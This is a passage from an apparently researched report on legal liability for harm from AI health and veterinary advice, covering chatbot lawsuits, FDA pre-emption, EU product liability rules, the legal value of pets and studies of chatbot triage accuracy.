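The same point weakens a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher of somebody else's content. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that Section 230 does not apply because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT's output. A company might have a better defence if its chatbot only displayed a passage from another website. Even then, the injured person could base the claim on the chatbot's design. Mekelburg reports in *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* that a judge in California's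 social media litigation ruled that Section 230 does not apply if plaintiffs do not seek to hold a company liable for allowing harmful content to exist.

### The cases so far

The parties in *Garcia* agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the dispute (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Google and Character.AI also agreed in principle to settle several other families' suits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The judge's 2025 ruling therefore shows only that claims like Garcia's can survive an early attempt to dismiss them. She never decided whether the app was defective or caused the death, and other courts do not have to follow her ruling.

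In February 2026 a California court coordinated *Raine* with other suits against OpenAI under one judge, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). *Raine* does not appear to have reached a verdict by early December. Some cases are in federal court, where a judge in April refused to pause a suit over a murder-suicide in favour of a related state case, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. That ruling was procedural and did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

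Several suits filed in California in 2026 concern medical or drug advice directly:

- In May, the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT "actively recommended" combining Xanax, an anti-anxiety drug, with the herbal substance kratom, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026).
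- In July, a former pastor, Scott Winters, alleged that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before he had a pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blockage in the lungs. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports his claim that the advice often came with spiritual guidance.
- In October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

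Winters and the woman's parents also accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a similar claim about mental health treatment. The accusation fits better when a chatbot writes a dosing schedule than when it explains what a drug does. Even if a court accepted it, the plaintiffs would still have to prove that the advice caused the injury. In the Winters case, OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. No court appears to have decided whether OpenAI is liable in any of these medical cases.

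Eight state attorneys general also announced suits on 14 October 2026, accusing OpenAI mainly of making unfounded claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Dangerous medical advice is among their examples. A state suing over deceptive claims usually does not have to prove that one answer caused one person's injury, which is the hardest part of a private case.

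### How FDA approval affects a claim

If the FDA had fully approved the chatbot, the man might have no claim. For human medical devices, federal law has since 1976 barred states from imposing safety requirements that differ from or add to federal ones. This rule, called pre-emption, can apply to jury verdicts as well as state statutes.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) involved a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery. The Supreme Court ruled that the FDA's premarket approval barred his claims about the catheter's safety. The FDA had examined that design and required the company to keep to it, so a state jury could not demand a different one. Patients can still sue if a company broke the FDA's requirements.

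The Court reached the opposite result in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), which concerned a pacemaker with 510(k) clearance. The FDA had found the pacemaker equivalent to an older device but had not imposed specific requirements on its design. The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a PMA review and only 20 on a 510(k).

| Product | Does federal device law usually bar an injury claim? |
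|---|---|
| Device with PMA | Yes, unless the company broke FDA requirements |
| Device with 510(k) clearance | Mostly no |
| Wellness product sold without FDA review | No |
| General chatbot sold without FDA review | No |

A patient injured by an unreviewed chatbot can therefore have a stronger legal position than one injured by a fully approved device. But this gives chatbot companies little reason to seek review. Very few AI-enabled devices have gone through PMA, so a health chatbot would more likely go through the 510(k) or De Novo route, and a 510(k) would give the company little protection from lawsuits. Clearance might not help the company at trial either. In surgical mesh litigation, some federal judges excluded 510(k) evidence because it revealed little about safety.

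### Whether lawsuits can replace review

The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works well when companies understand their risks better than a regulator does. He thought regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm they cause or are unlikely to be sued. AI companies know far more about their models than the FDA does, and they change those models often. People can also sue over a general chatbot's advice without anyone first deciding whether the chatbot is a medical device.

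Large companies can afford to pay an injured user, but small app makers may not be able to. Aura Labs, for example, could not pay the judgment in its FTC case. Many injured users will also never sue. Someone whose watch shows falsely normal blood pressure may have a stroke years later without suspecting the watch, and a person who loses two days' wages because of bad advice will struggle to find a lawyer.

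Lawsuits are also slow. *Garcia* took 15 months from filing to settlement, and the public learned nothing about how often the app gave dangerous answers. A premarket reviewer could require that information.

Besides damages, Nelson's parents want the court to pause ChatGPT Health, Gizmodo reported. A pause would be closer to regulation than damages would be. But OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health seven months after Nelson died, so his conversations are limited evidence about how safe it is. The judge would also have no FDA review of the product to consult. Lawsuits give large companies a reason to be careful and can compensate some victims, but they are a poor substitute for testing a product before people rely on it.

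### The EU's new liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. American courts have not settled whether software is one. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software. A chatbot already on sale could come under the new rules if its maker substantially modifies it after that date.

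If the man with chest pain lived in Belgium, he would still have to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but the directive would make this easier. Once he showed his claim was plausible, the court could order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results. If the company refused, the court would presume the chatbot was defective. The court would also have to presume a defect, causation or both if he showed they were likely but technical complexity made them excessively difficult to prove. The company could try to rebut these presumptions, but it could not use its terms of service to exclude liability.

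The court would also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. This helps people injured by regulated medical devices, which have many such requirements, more than users of a general chatbot, which has few. The gap in regulation therefore also weakens a chatbot user's claim for compensation.

Companies may still argue that a chatbot's answer is information, which the new directive's preamble says is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours. The author had meant minutes, and a reader had a painful reaction. The court ruled under the old directive that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot differs from a newspaper because its software generates the advice,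 and the new directive covers that software, but courts will have to decide how much this difference matters.

The European Commission had also proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Doctors and developers

Suppose the man had instead seen a doctor, who sent him home after decision-support software ranked acid reflux as the most likely cause. He could sue the doctor for failing to act as a competent doctor would. The software's advice would rarely excuse the doctor for ignoring an obvious warning sign such as the pain in the man's arm.

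The developer would answer that the doctor made the decision. American courts have often accepted a similar argument from makers of prescription drugs and devices, who can usually meet their duty to warn by informing the doctor instead of the patient. The FDA's rules on decision support strengthen the developer's position, because some software avoids review only if a doctor can check the basis for its advice.

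In comments to the FDA on generative AI, reported by Vaidya, provider groups objected that a doctor cannot examine the training data or measure the error rate, whereas the developer can. AMA policy goes further on autonomous systems, holding that their developers should accept liability for misdiagnoses and carry insurance to cover them. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards took a position closer to the developers', recommending that doctors who choose to use AI take responsibility for how they respond to its advice.

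Whether the doctor or the developer should be liable depends on the kind of error. A doctor should be liable for missing a symptom that the patient mentioned, but has little chance of noticing that software underestimates heart risk in women because its developers trained it mostly on men. The FDA can require developers to test for the second kind of error in the devices it reviews, but state courts, not the FDA, decide who pays, and contracts can shift the cost again. A large hospital may be able to make a developer promise to cover its losses, while a small practice may have to accept the developer's standard terms.

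## Liability when advice harms an animal

A man whose heart was damaged because he followed a chatbot's advice about chest pain could claim for the injury, his lost earnings and his suffering. If the chatbot's advice had instead led to his dog's death, most American courts would treat his loss as property damage. Pets are property in all 50 states, according to Venable (2025), including the few where divorce courts give a dog more consideration than other property. An owner can therefore prove every part of a case and still receive less than it cost to bring.

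### How courts value an animal

In *Strickland v. Medlen* (2013), the Supreme Court of Texas ruled that the Medlen family could not recover the sentimental value of their dog, Avery, from the shelter worker who had mistakenly put him on the euthanasia list. Avery, a mixed breed, had escaped from the family's yard in June 2009 and ended up in a Fort Worth animal shelter, where staff tagged his cage to show that his owners were coming back for him. Under a rule from 1891, owners in Texas can claim a dog's market value or, if that can't be established, the economic value of its "usefulness and services", which can include training, breeding potential, replacement cost and vet bills.

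The court noted that Texans cannot claim for the lost companionship of a sibling or close friend, and thought it strange to give pet owners more. It also accepted warnings from veterinary and kennel groups that bigger awards would make care more expensive, so that some owners would skip treatment or give up their pets. The Medlens had a good reply to the first point, which was that Texas allows sentimental damages for family heirlooms. They could apparently have claimed such damages if Avery's body had been stuffed and somebody had destroyed it. The court was unpersuaded and left any change to the legislature.

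Georgia's rule is more generous to owners who pay for treatment. Robert and Elizabeth Monyak left two dogs at a kennel, along with arthritis medicine for the larger one. They alleged that the kennel gave toxic doses of the medicine to Lola, their small dachshund mix, whose kidneys failed. She died after nine months of care that included dialysis, and the couple claimed more than $67,000 in veterinary and other expenses. The kennel argued that Lola had no market value and that the couple could recover no more than that value.

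In *Barking Hound Village, LLC v. Monyak* (2016), the Supreme Court of Georgia refused to limit damages to the dog's market value. It allowed the owners to recover that value plus interest and any reasonable treatment costs, even if the costs far exceeded the value. The court relied partly on an 1870 legal treatise that argued a stricter rule would encourage owners to neglect an injured animal. But it refused to award damages for the bond between owner and dog, which it called "beyond legal measure", as the ABA Journal reported in *Dog owners can recover medical costs in negligence suit against kennel*.

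Most states let owners recover reasonable treatment costs, according to the Georgia court. A defendant therefore owes much more for a mistake that leaves a dog on dialysis for months than for one that kills it overnight. If a wrong scan result leads an owner to put down a healthy dog, the owner has no later treatment costs to claim.

### Rulings that allow more

A few courts have allowed owners compensation for emotional distress. In 1978, a Florida appeals court upheld a $13,000 award against an animal hospital where a dog was severely burned, though another Florida appeals court refused emotional damages in 2004. New York's Appellate Division called it "well established" in *Jason v. Parks* that owners cannot recover for distress when someone negligently kills their dog.

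A Brooklyn trial judge made an exception in *DeBlase v Hill* (2025). Nan DeBlase was walking her son's dachshund, Duke, across a street when a driver went through a stop sign and killed him. The judge let her claim for emotional distress because the dog was leashed to her and she was in danger herself. Her son, who owned Duke but was not there, could claim only for the dog's value and costs such as vet bills. The family put Duke's value and the vet bills at $1,979.84 in total.

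The judge wrote that veterinary surgery would not qualify, because a surgeon does not put the owner in danger. The state's veterinary society, NYSVMS, calls the ruling very narrow but warns that such rulings often lead to broader ones. Vet Candy's *New York judge declares dog an immediate family member* reports that the case went to appeal.

So far the trend has not continued. On 25 November 2026 an appellate court for another part of New York decided *Gross v Erreyes*, in which a car jumped the kerb and killed a dog beside its owner. The New York Appellate Digest reports that the court rejected the owner's claim for witnessing the dog's death but let him sue for fearing for his own life. Neither ruling would help an owner who follows bad advice from an app, because that owner is in no physical danger.

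### An owner against a vet

In a malpractice suit, the owner must prove that the vet fell below the profession's standard of care in that area and that this caused the loss (Animal Legal & Historical Center, *Detailed Discussion of Veterinarian Malpractice*). The standard is that of vets with similar training, and a specialist may have to meet a higher one (Justia, *Veterinary Malpractice Law*).

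A case reported in Dogster's *The Algorithm in the Exam Room* shows what such a dispute might involve. A clinic took cells from a dog's lump and ran them through Imagyst, an AI tool that analyses cells and returns a report for the vet to review. The report is said to have noted two cell types commonly associated with cancer but classified the lump as inflammation. The surgeons therefore cut out less of the surrounding tissue than they would have for a cancer. A university laboratory later found an aggressive cancer, which the surgeons had not completely removed.

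Dogster's account does not establish that anyone was negligent, but an owner in this position would have a fairly good argument. The warning signs were in the report, and a careful vet might have asked a pathologist to look before operating. The owner's expert witness could cite AAVSB (2025), which tells vets they are responsible for verifying all AI outputs. The lawyer Elizabeth Butterworth Stutts writes that a reputable company should offer a second reading of an X-ray, often by a team of radiologists, if the vet questions the first. A vet who doubted the first reading and did not use such a service would find that hard to explain.

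The owner's case is weaker if the AI misses a faint tumour that most general vets would also have missed, because the law requires reasonable care, not a correct diagnosis. The owner could still argue that relying on the tool at all was careless. In AVMA's *Artificial intelligence in veterinary medicine*, the radiologist Eli Cohen questions whether it is ethical to shift responsibility to general vets who use a product of unknown accuracy. A vet would be much easier to criticise for using software built for cats and dogs on a horse's ultrasound, which is one of Cohen's examples of misuse.

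Cohen is especially worried about readings that lead to euthanasia. These cases are also hard to bring, because after a cremation the images may be the owner's only evidence that the dog was healthy. Owners can face another obstacle if a public university runs the hospital. O'Brien reports in *Woman can't sue Purdue over dog's death, Ind. court says* (2026) that an Indiana appeals court barred a suit over a dog's death at Purdue University's animal hospital.

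No court appears to have decided a malpractice case about a vet's use of AI, and one likely reason is that the sums involved are small. In a North Carolina malpractice case over a 12-year-old dog, the owners received $3,105.72, covering the dog's treatment and the cost of a similar dog. A lawyer working for a third of that would earn about $1,035, and an expert witness could easily cost more. Many disputes probably end in a refund, a settlement or a small claims court, none of which sets a precedent.

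### The vet's claim against the vendor

A vet who has to compensate an owner may try to recover the money from the company that sold the AI tool. Whether the vet can do so depends largely on their contract with the company. Business software contracts commonly disclaim any promise that the results are accurate, make the customer responsible for checking them, and cap the vendor's total liability at the fees paid over some period.

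Suppose a clinic pays $300 a month for an AI tool that reads X-rays, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees. If the clinic settles with an owner for $5,000, it can recover at most $3,600 from the vendor, and only if it shows that the vendor broke a promise or a legal duty. A clause requiring a vet to review every result may defeat the claim. American courts are generally more willing to enforce such terms between businesses than against an injured consumer.

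The vet has a better chance against the vendor if the vendor gave a false accuracy figure, because courts are often reluctant to let a contract excuse fraud. The written disclosures that the Veterinary AI Transparency Alliance wants from vendors would therefore be useful evidence. They could also hurt the vet, who would have trouble blaming the vendor for a disclosed weakness.

The owner never signed the clinic's contract with the vendor, so the liability cap in that contract would not normally limit the owner's direct claim against the vendor. The vendor would probably argue that the vet made the decision, just as developers of software for doctors argue that the doctor did.

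### What insurers say

When a vet loses a liability case, insurance usually pays. In 2025, a policy from AVMA PLIT, the AVMA's insurance programme, cost a small-animal vet $313, according to Today's Veterinary Business (2026). The policy covers up to $1 million per occurrence and $3 million in total. The low price is consistent with small awards for pets.

Most policies exclude fraud and contract disputes unrelated to professional services. A claim that a vet relied carelessly on an AI reading would probably be covered as ordinary malpractice, but a fee dispute between a clinic and a vendor probably would not. A clinic that agrees in its software contract to cover the vendor's losses should ask its insurer whether the policy extends to that promise.

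Malpractice claims and board complaints are still rising, according to AVMA PLIT's *10 Practical Tips for Minimizing Liability Risk in Veterinary Practice* (2026). Common allegations include poor communication, failure to offer diagnostic tests and failure to refer an animal to a specialist. AVMA PLIT says that in many of these cases the medical care was appropriate. None of these allegations is specific to AI, but an owner could allege failure to refer against a vet who used software instead of a radiologist.

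The programme's chief executive told an AVMA (2024) forum that it defends its members aggressively and cannot settle without their consent. This protects a vet's reputation but may leave an owner with a $1,500 claim facing an insurer's lawyers. If premiums do not depend on which AI tools a clinic uses, they give vets no reason to choose a well-tested one.

### An owner against an app

Suppose a dog swallows a sock, an app tells its owner to wait until morning, and the sock tears the dog's gut overnight. The owner has no vet to sue for malpractice, so they have to claim that the company was negligent or that its product was defective. They face the same obstacles as a person harmed by an app's medical advice, including whether software is legally a product.

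The owner can claim only for what the delay added, because the dog would have needed surgery even if the app had given good advice. If prompt surgery would have cost $4,000 and the late operation costs $7,000, the claim is worth $3,000. If the dog dies during the night, there is no operation to pay for, and the owner may recover only the dog's market value, which is little for an ageing mongrel.

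The app's terms of service can also limit an owner's damages more easily than in a case of human injury. The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, presumes that limits on a consumer's damages for personal injury are unfair. That presumption does not cover an injured pet. A court might therefore enforce a term that caps damages at $100, though courts have not settled whether the code applies to online software.

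Tennessee may be one of the better places to sue an app company over advice that killed a pet. A state law passed in 2000 allows up to $5,000 for the emotional loss of a dog or cat. It exempts vets and animal shelters from paying for negligence, but an app company is neither. Veterinary and pet industry groups told the court in *DeBlase* that the law applies when the pet is on its owner's property or under the owner's control. That would cover most pets whose owners consult an app at home. The owner would still have to prove that the company was negligent and that the advice caused the death.

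Tennessee's approach also partly addresses the Texas court's concern about the price of care. Lawmakers elsewhere could make software companies liable for higher damages without doing the same to vets, although the companies might then charge clinics more.

### Farm animals and horses

Farm animals have a market price, so an owner's claim can be substantial even though the law treats the animals as property. If software that monitors a dairy herd misses an outbreak and 40 cows worth $3,000 each die, their market value alone is $120,000. A single racehorse or breeding bull can be worth more than that.

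Some courts also compensate owners for income lost when a working animal is harmed. Georgia's highest court set out the rules in two old cases, one about a mare that stepped through a rotten bridge and the other about a horse burned by chemicals. If the animal survives, the owner can claim lost hire and reduced value, together up to the animal's full market value, plus treatment costs. If it dies, the owner can claim its full value and treatment costs but not lost hire. A court might treat a sick cow's lost milk in the same way.

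A farmer with a six-figure loss and good production records can probably find a lawyer. The contract is the larger problem, because the farmer is a business customer. A $3,600 liability cap makes little difference to most pet claims, but it would reduce the claim for the 40 cows by 97%.

### Whether the threat of lawsuits pays for testing

A company's expected liability per use indicates how much these rules encourage it to test its product. This liability is the chance that a use causes harm, multiplied by the share of harms that lead to a successful claim and by the average award. All the figures below are invented.

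| | Pet | Dairy herd | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm per use | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Harms that lead to a successful claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Average award | $1,500 | $120,000 | $1 million |
| Expected liability per use | 1.5 cents | $1.20 | $10 |
| Expected liability over a million uses | $15,000 | $1.2 million | $10 million |

Suppose a validation study costs $200,000 and lets a company fix enough faults to halve the harm its product causes. Over a million uses, the study saves the maker of the human product $5 million in liability, so paying for it is an easy decision. It saves the maker of the pet product only $7,500. For the herd product, the saving is $600,000 over a million uses but only $60,000 over 100,000, and a specialised farm tool may never reach a million.

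The pet study could still be worth doing for everyone else. A million uses harm 1,000 pets. At $1,500 per pet, their owners lose $1.5 million, and the company pays 1% of that. Halving the harm would save owners $750,000, nearly four times the cost of the study, even without counting the owners' grief or the animals' suffering.

Higher awards alone would not change the company's decision. Adding Tennessee's maximum of $5,000 to each award raises the expected liability to $65,000, and halving that saves $32,500. But if one harmed owner in ten also won a claim, the saving would be $325,000, enough to cover the cost of the study. Larger awards might indirectly lead to that many successful claims by making more cases worth a lawyer's time.

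The model leaves out reputation, which may matter more than damages to a company that sells to vets. If a large chain of clinics cancels its subscription after a few bad misses, the company could lose far more than $15,000. Reputation is a weaker incentive to fix faults that customers rarely discover. The model also leaves out the company's own legal costs, which could exceed a pet owner's potential award even if the company wins, and the extra sales that good test results might bring. However, a study can also create evidence against the company. If it finds a high error rate and the company sells the product anyway, an owner's lawyer may be able to obtain the results.

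## Evidence of harm to people who follow AI health advice

Nobody knows how often AI health advice injures the people who follow it, partly because makers of general chatbots do not have to report injuries. The best evidence comes from experiments, most of which used written cases instead of sick people.

### How many people ask

In June 2026, 34% of American adults said they had used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. A quarter had used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

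Other estimates are higher than Pew's 15%. West Health (2026), a research group working with the pollster Gallup, put the share at one in four adults in late 2025, or over 66 million people. *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care* reports OpenAI's estimate of about three in five adults within three months. The independent surveys are a safer guide, since OpenAI benefits from its products looking popular. If West Health's count of adults is right, Pew's 15% amounts to about 40 million people.

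Many of these conversations happen when clinics are closed. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Nearly one in five concerned the user's own symptoms or condition, and questions about personal symptoms became more common in the evening.

The health research organisation KFF polled Americans in early 2026 and found that younger adults were more likely than older ones to skip the doctor after asking an AI about their health. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* reports that, across all ages in the poll, 58% of people who asked about physical health followed up with a health care provider, and 42% of those who asked about mental health followed up with a professional. The poll does not show how many of the others needed to, so it does not separate people who could safely stay at home with a cold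 from people who should have sought care for pneumonia.

### The Oxford experiment

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

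When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The group without a chatbot had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition and chose the right level of care about as often.

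The chatbots therefore made people worse at identifying the problem, but not measurably worse at deciding where to go for care. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent their cases were. These results are good evidence that the chatbots were no better than a search engine, but weaker evidence that they made people's decisions more dangerous.

The data are from August to October 2024, and companies have since replaced the models tested. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to know more medicine but were unsure whether people using them would do better.

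### Why a good model can fail with a real user

The models did well alone because the researchers gave them the whole scenario, whereas real users leave things out. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those.

Partly for this reason, the models named a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations with users. They suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, about a third of them correct, and users were not much better than chance at picking the right ones. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

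Doctors fill in missing information by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new patients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final one.

In *SymptomAI*, Google researchers Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users, who described their own symptoms, to five versions of an AI agent. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four drew out more information through follow-up questions or a longer conversation, and were about 28% more accurate on average. A company could make this change by rewriting a chatbot's instructions, without training a new model.

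Premarket review could detect this problem if it included tests with real users, as UpDoc's did. Simulated users are a poor substitute. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with AI-simulated patients, the results were better than with people and barely predicted which scenarios people would find hard. Actors playing patients, which the FDA has suggested, might have the same fault if they describe symptoms more completely than a frightened person would.

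Users' opinions are also no substitute for evidence about harm. In Pew's survey, 95% of people who used chatbots for health found the information at least somewhat helpful. But in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors saw clear differences between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in accuracy and potential harm, while ten laypeople rated all three favourably. The sample was very small, but the result suggests that satisfied users may not notice bad advice.

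### How ChatGPT Health sorted emergencies

For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing ChatGPT Health two days after its launch. They wrote 60 cases and entered each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and sex and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. For each of the 960 messages, ChatGPT Health had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now.

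In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (51.6%), the AI recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The 64 responses came from only four cases, each involving either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The result therefore does not mean that the AI misses half of all emergencies. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and the AI made no such errors in a separate set of 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta.

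The failures involved patients who were getting worse but did not yet look desperately ill. One answer about asthma described a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In borderline cases, reassuring comments from friends or family raised the share of recommendations that changed from 3.3% to 13.3%, and about half of the changes were towards less urgent care.

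ChatGPT Health also recommended more urgent care than needed in 83 of 128 responses to minor cases (64.8%). Most of these responses recommended a scheduled appointment, and none recommended an emergency department. Overall accuracy was 77.9% when the cases included measurements such as blood tests and 54.6% when they included only symptoms, which are all that most people at home can describe.

The most worrying fault was that a banner linking to a suicide crisis line appeared in all 16 responses to a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts, but in none of the 16 when the same message also included normal blood test results. Those results have no bearing on whether someone needs a crisis line. The fault could affect many people, because KFF found that 41% of those who use AI for health information have uploaded personal medical information such as test results.

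A basic premarket test could have found this fault, but OpenAI did not have to submit one. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may need premarket safety evaluation like that for medical devices.

### What tests of newer models found

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue that the 51.6% figure depends heavily on how the questions were asked by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who required a single-letter answer and did not allow clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the 60 cases, without the 16 variations, to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, two Claude 4.6 models and two Gemini 3 models. They also rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely. They did not test ChatGPT Health.

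| Wording of the four emergency cases | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with explanation | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Patient's own words | Free text | 50.0% |
| Patient's own words | One of four letters only | 20.8% |

The free-text answers were less dangerous than the 50% figure suggests. Every answer counted as under-triage recommended care within 24 to 48 hours or sooner, and most told the patient when to go to the emergency department instead. A one-letter score omits most of the advice in a typical answer about ketoacidosis, which told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, see a doctor today, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or they could not check them.

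This is a convincing objection to the number, but it does not show that the advice is safe. A conditional instruction helps only if the user reads, understands and acts on it, and the Oxford participants often failed to use correct advice. The models also rated one asthma case too low in most runs, whatever the format, although the doctor who checked a sample of the answers did not agree that this case needed an emergency department. The FDA would have to choose a format before it could set a pass mark for chatbots, because the same model could pass in one format and fail in another.

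Other tests had mixed results. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases. The best model chose the right level of care 74% of the time. Newer models were not better overall, although reasoning models had improved at recognising cases that people could treat at home. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini recognised all five emergencies, while the NHS's online symptom checker directed a patient with a dangerous form of glaucoma to a phone call with a nurse. Both chatbots were too cautious about a kidney infection. Five emergencies are too few to show that the chatbots are safer, but the glaucoma case shows that official tools also make mistakes.

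### The bromide case

In the best-known case of individual injury, a 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride, a component of table salt, from his diet. As Illingworth recounts in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, he consulted ChatGPT and read that bromide could replace chloride. He then ate sodium bromide instead of salt for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and within a day he was hallucinating. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 230 times the upper limit of the normal range. He spent three weeks in hospital.

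The blood test is strong evidence that bromide poisoned him. The link to ChatGPT is less certain, because it depends on exactly what he asked and what ChatGPT answered. The statement that bromide can replace chloride may be true of a chemical process but dangerous as dietary advice. He had also studied nutrition at college and chose to experiment on himself.

A case report can show that a kind of harm is possible but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many people asked a similar question and got a safe answer. It also can't show whether the man would have found the same idea on a website. But other people can test what it describes. In October 2026, Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots and none repeated the mistake, though he found their answers incomplete.

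No existing American control would have caught this error in advance. Premarket review would have helped only if a tester had thought to ask about replacing salt. Mandatory incident reports would have been more useful, because one report could have led every chatbot company to check its product. The man could have sued, like the families whose cases over drug advice are pending, but his decision to experiment would have weakened his claim.

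### Harms that reporting systems miss

A blood test can identify bromide poisoning, but no comparable test shows why a patient delayed care. Someone who waited two days with appendicitis looks the same whether they followed advice from a chatbot or a relative, or were simply optimistic. A study described in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* gave ChatGPT-4 incomplete questions like those people ask when diagnosing themselves, and only 31% of its 94 answers were judged correct by both experts and laypeople. The researchers did not measure whether anyone got treatment late.

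The closest evidence from actual care concerns older, rule-based triage tools. A systematic review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found four studies, with under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%. None reported a serious injury attributable to the tools. That is only mildly reassuring, because one of the studies covered just 126 assessments. If one assessment in 1,000 led to a serious injury, a study that size would have an 88% chance of seeing none.

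False reassurance is hard to catch for the same reason, and few cases lead to lawsuits. The FDA's idea of having clinicians review samples of conversations would help only if chatbots counted as medical devices. Hospitals could instead ask patients who arrive late whether they had consulted a chatbot, which would be cheap and would not require the FDA to decide whether chatbots are medical devices.

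Overly urgent advice can also change what people do. In one study in the review, 60% of the people who got such advice intended to follow it. An unnecessary visit can be expensive for someone without insurance. No control deals with this well. The loss is usually too small to sue over, and a company that fears lawsuits has a reason to make its chatbot more cautious, which would produce more false alarms.

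Bad advice about treatments can also do harm slowly. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reported a test in which a fifth of the answers from five chatbots were "highly problematic". Researchers at a Canadian university asked six chatbots common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, conditions for which some clinics sell stem cell treatments. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private providers, according to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026). A parent who believes such information could spend a great deal on a treatment that does nothing.

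Consumer law covers part of this problem. The FTC can act against an American clinic that advertises a treatment without evidence, or a company that advertises a supplement without evidence. It is harder to act against a company whose chatbot repeats the claim if the company sells neither the treatment nor the supplement. The same gap exists when a chatbot helps somebody plan a dangerously restrictive diet. There is little measured evidence of injuries from chatbot advice on supplements or eating, and people with eating disorders may hide both their diet and their conversations with the chatbot.

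Bad advice harms only people who act on it. For *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), Yun and Bickmore surveyed 63 people who used chatbots for health information. Thirty had followed the advice and 12 had checked it against another source. People were less likely to follow advice from chatbots than from search engines, but also less likely to check it.

### Evidence of benefit

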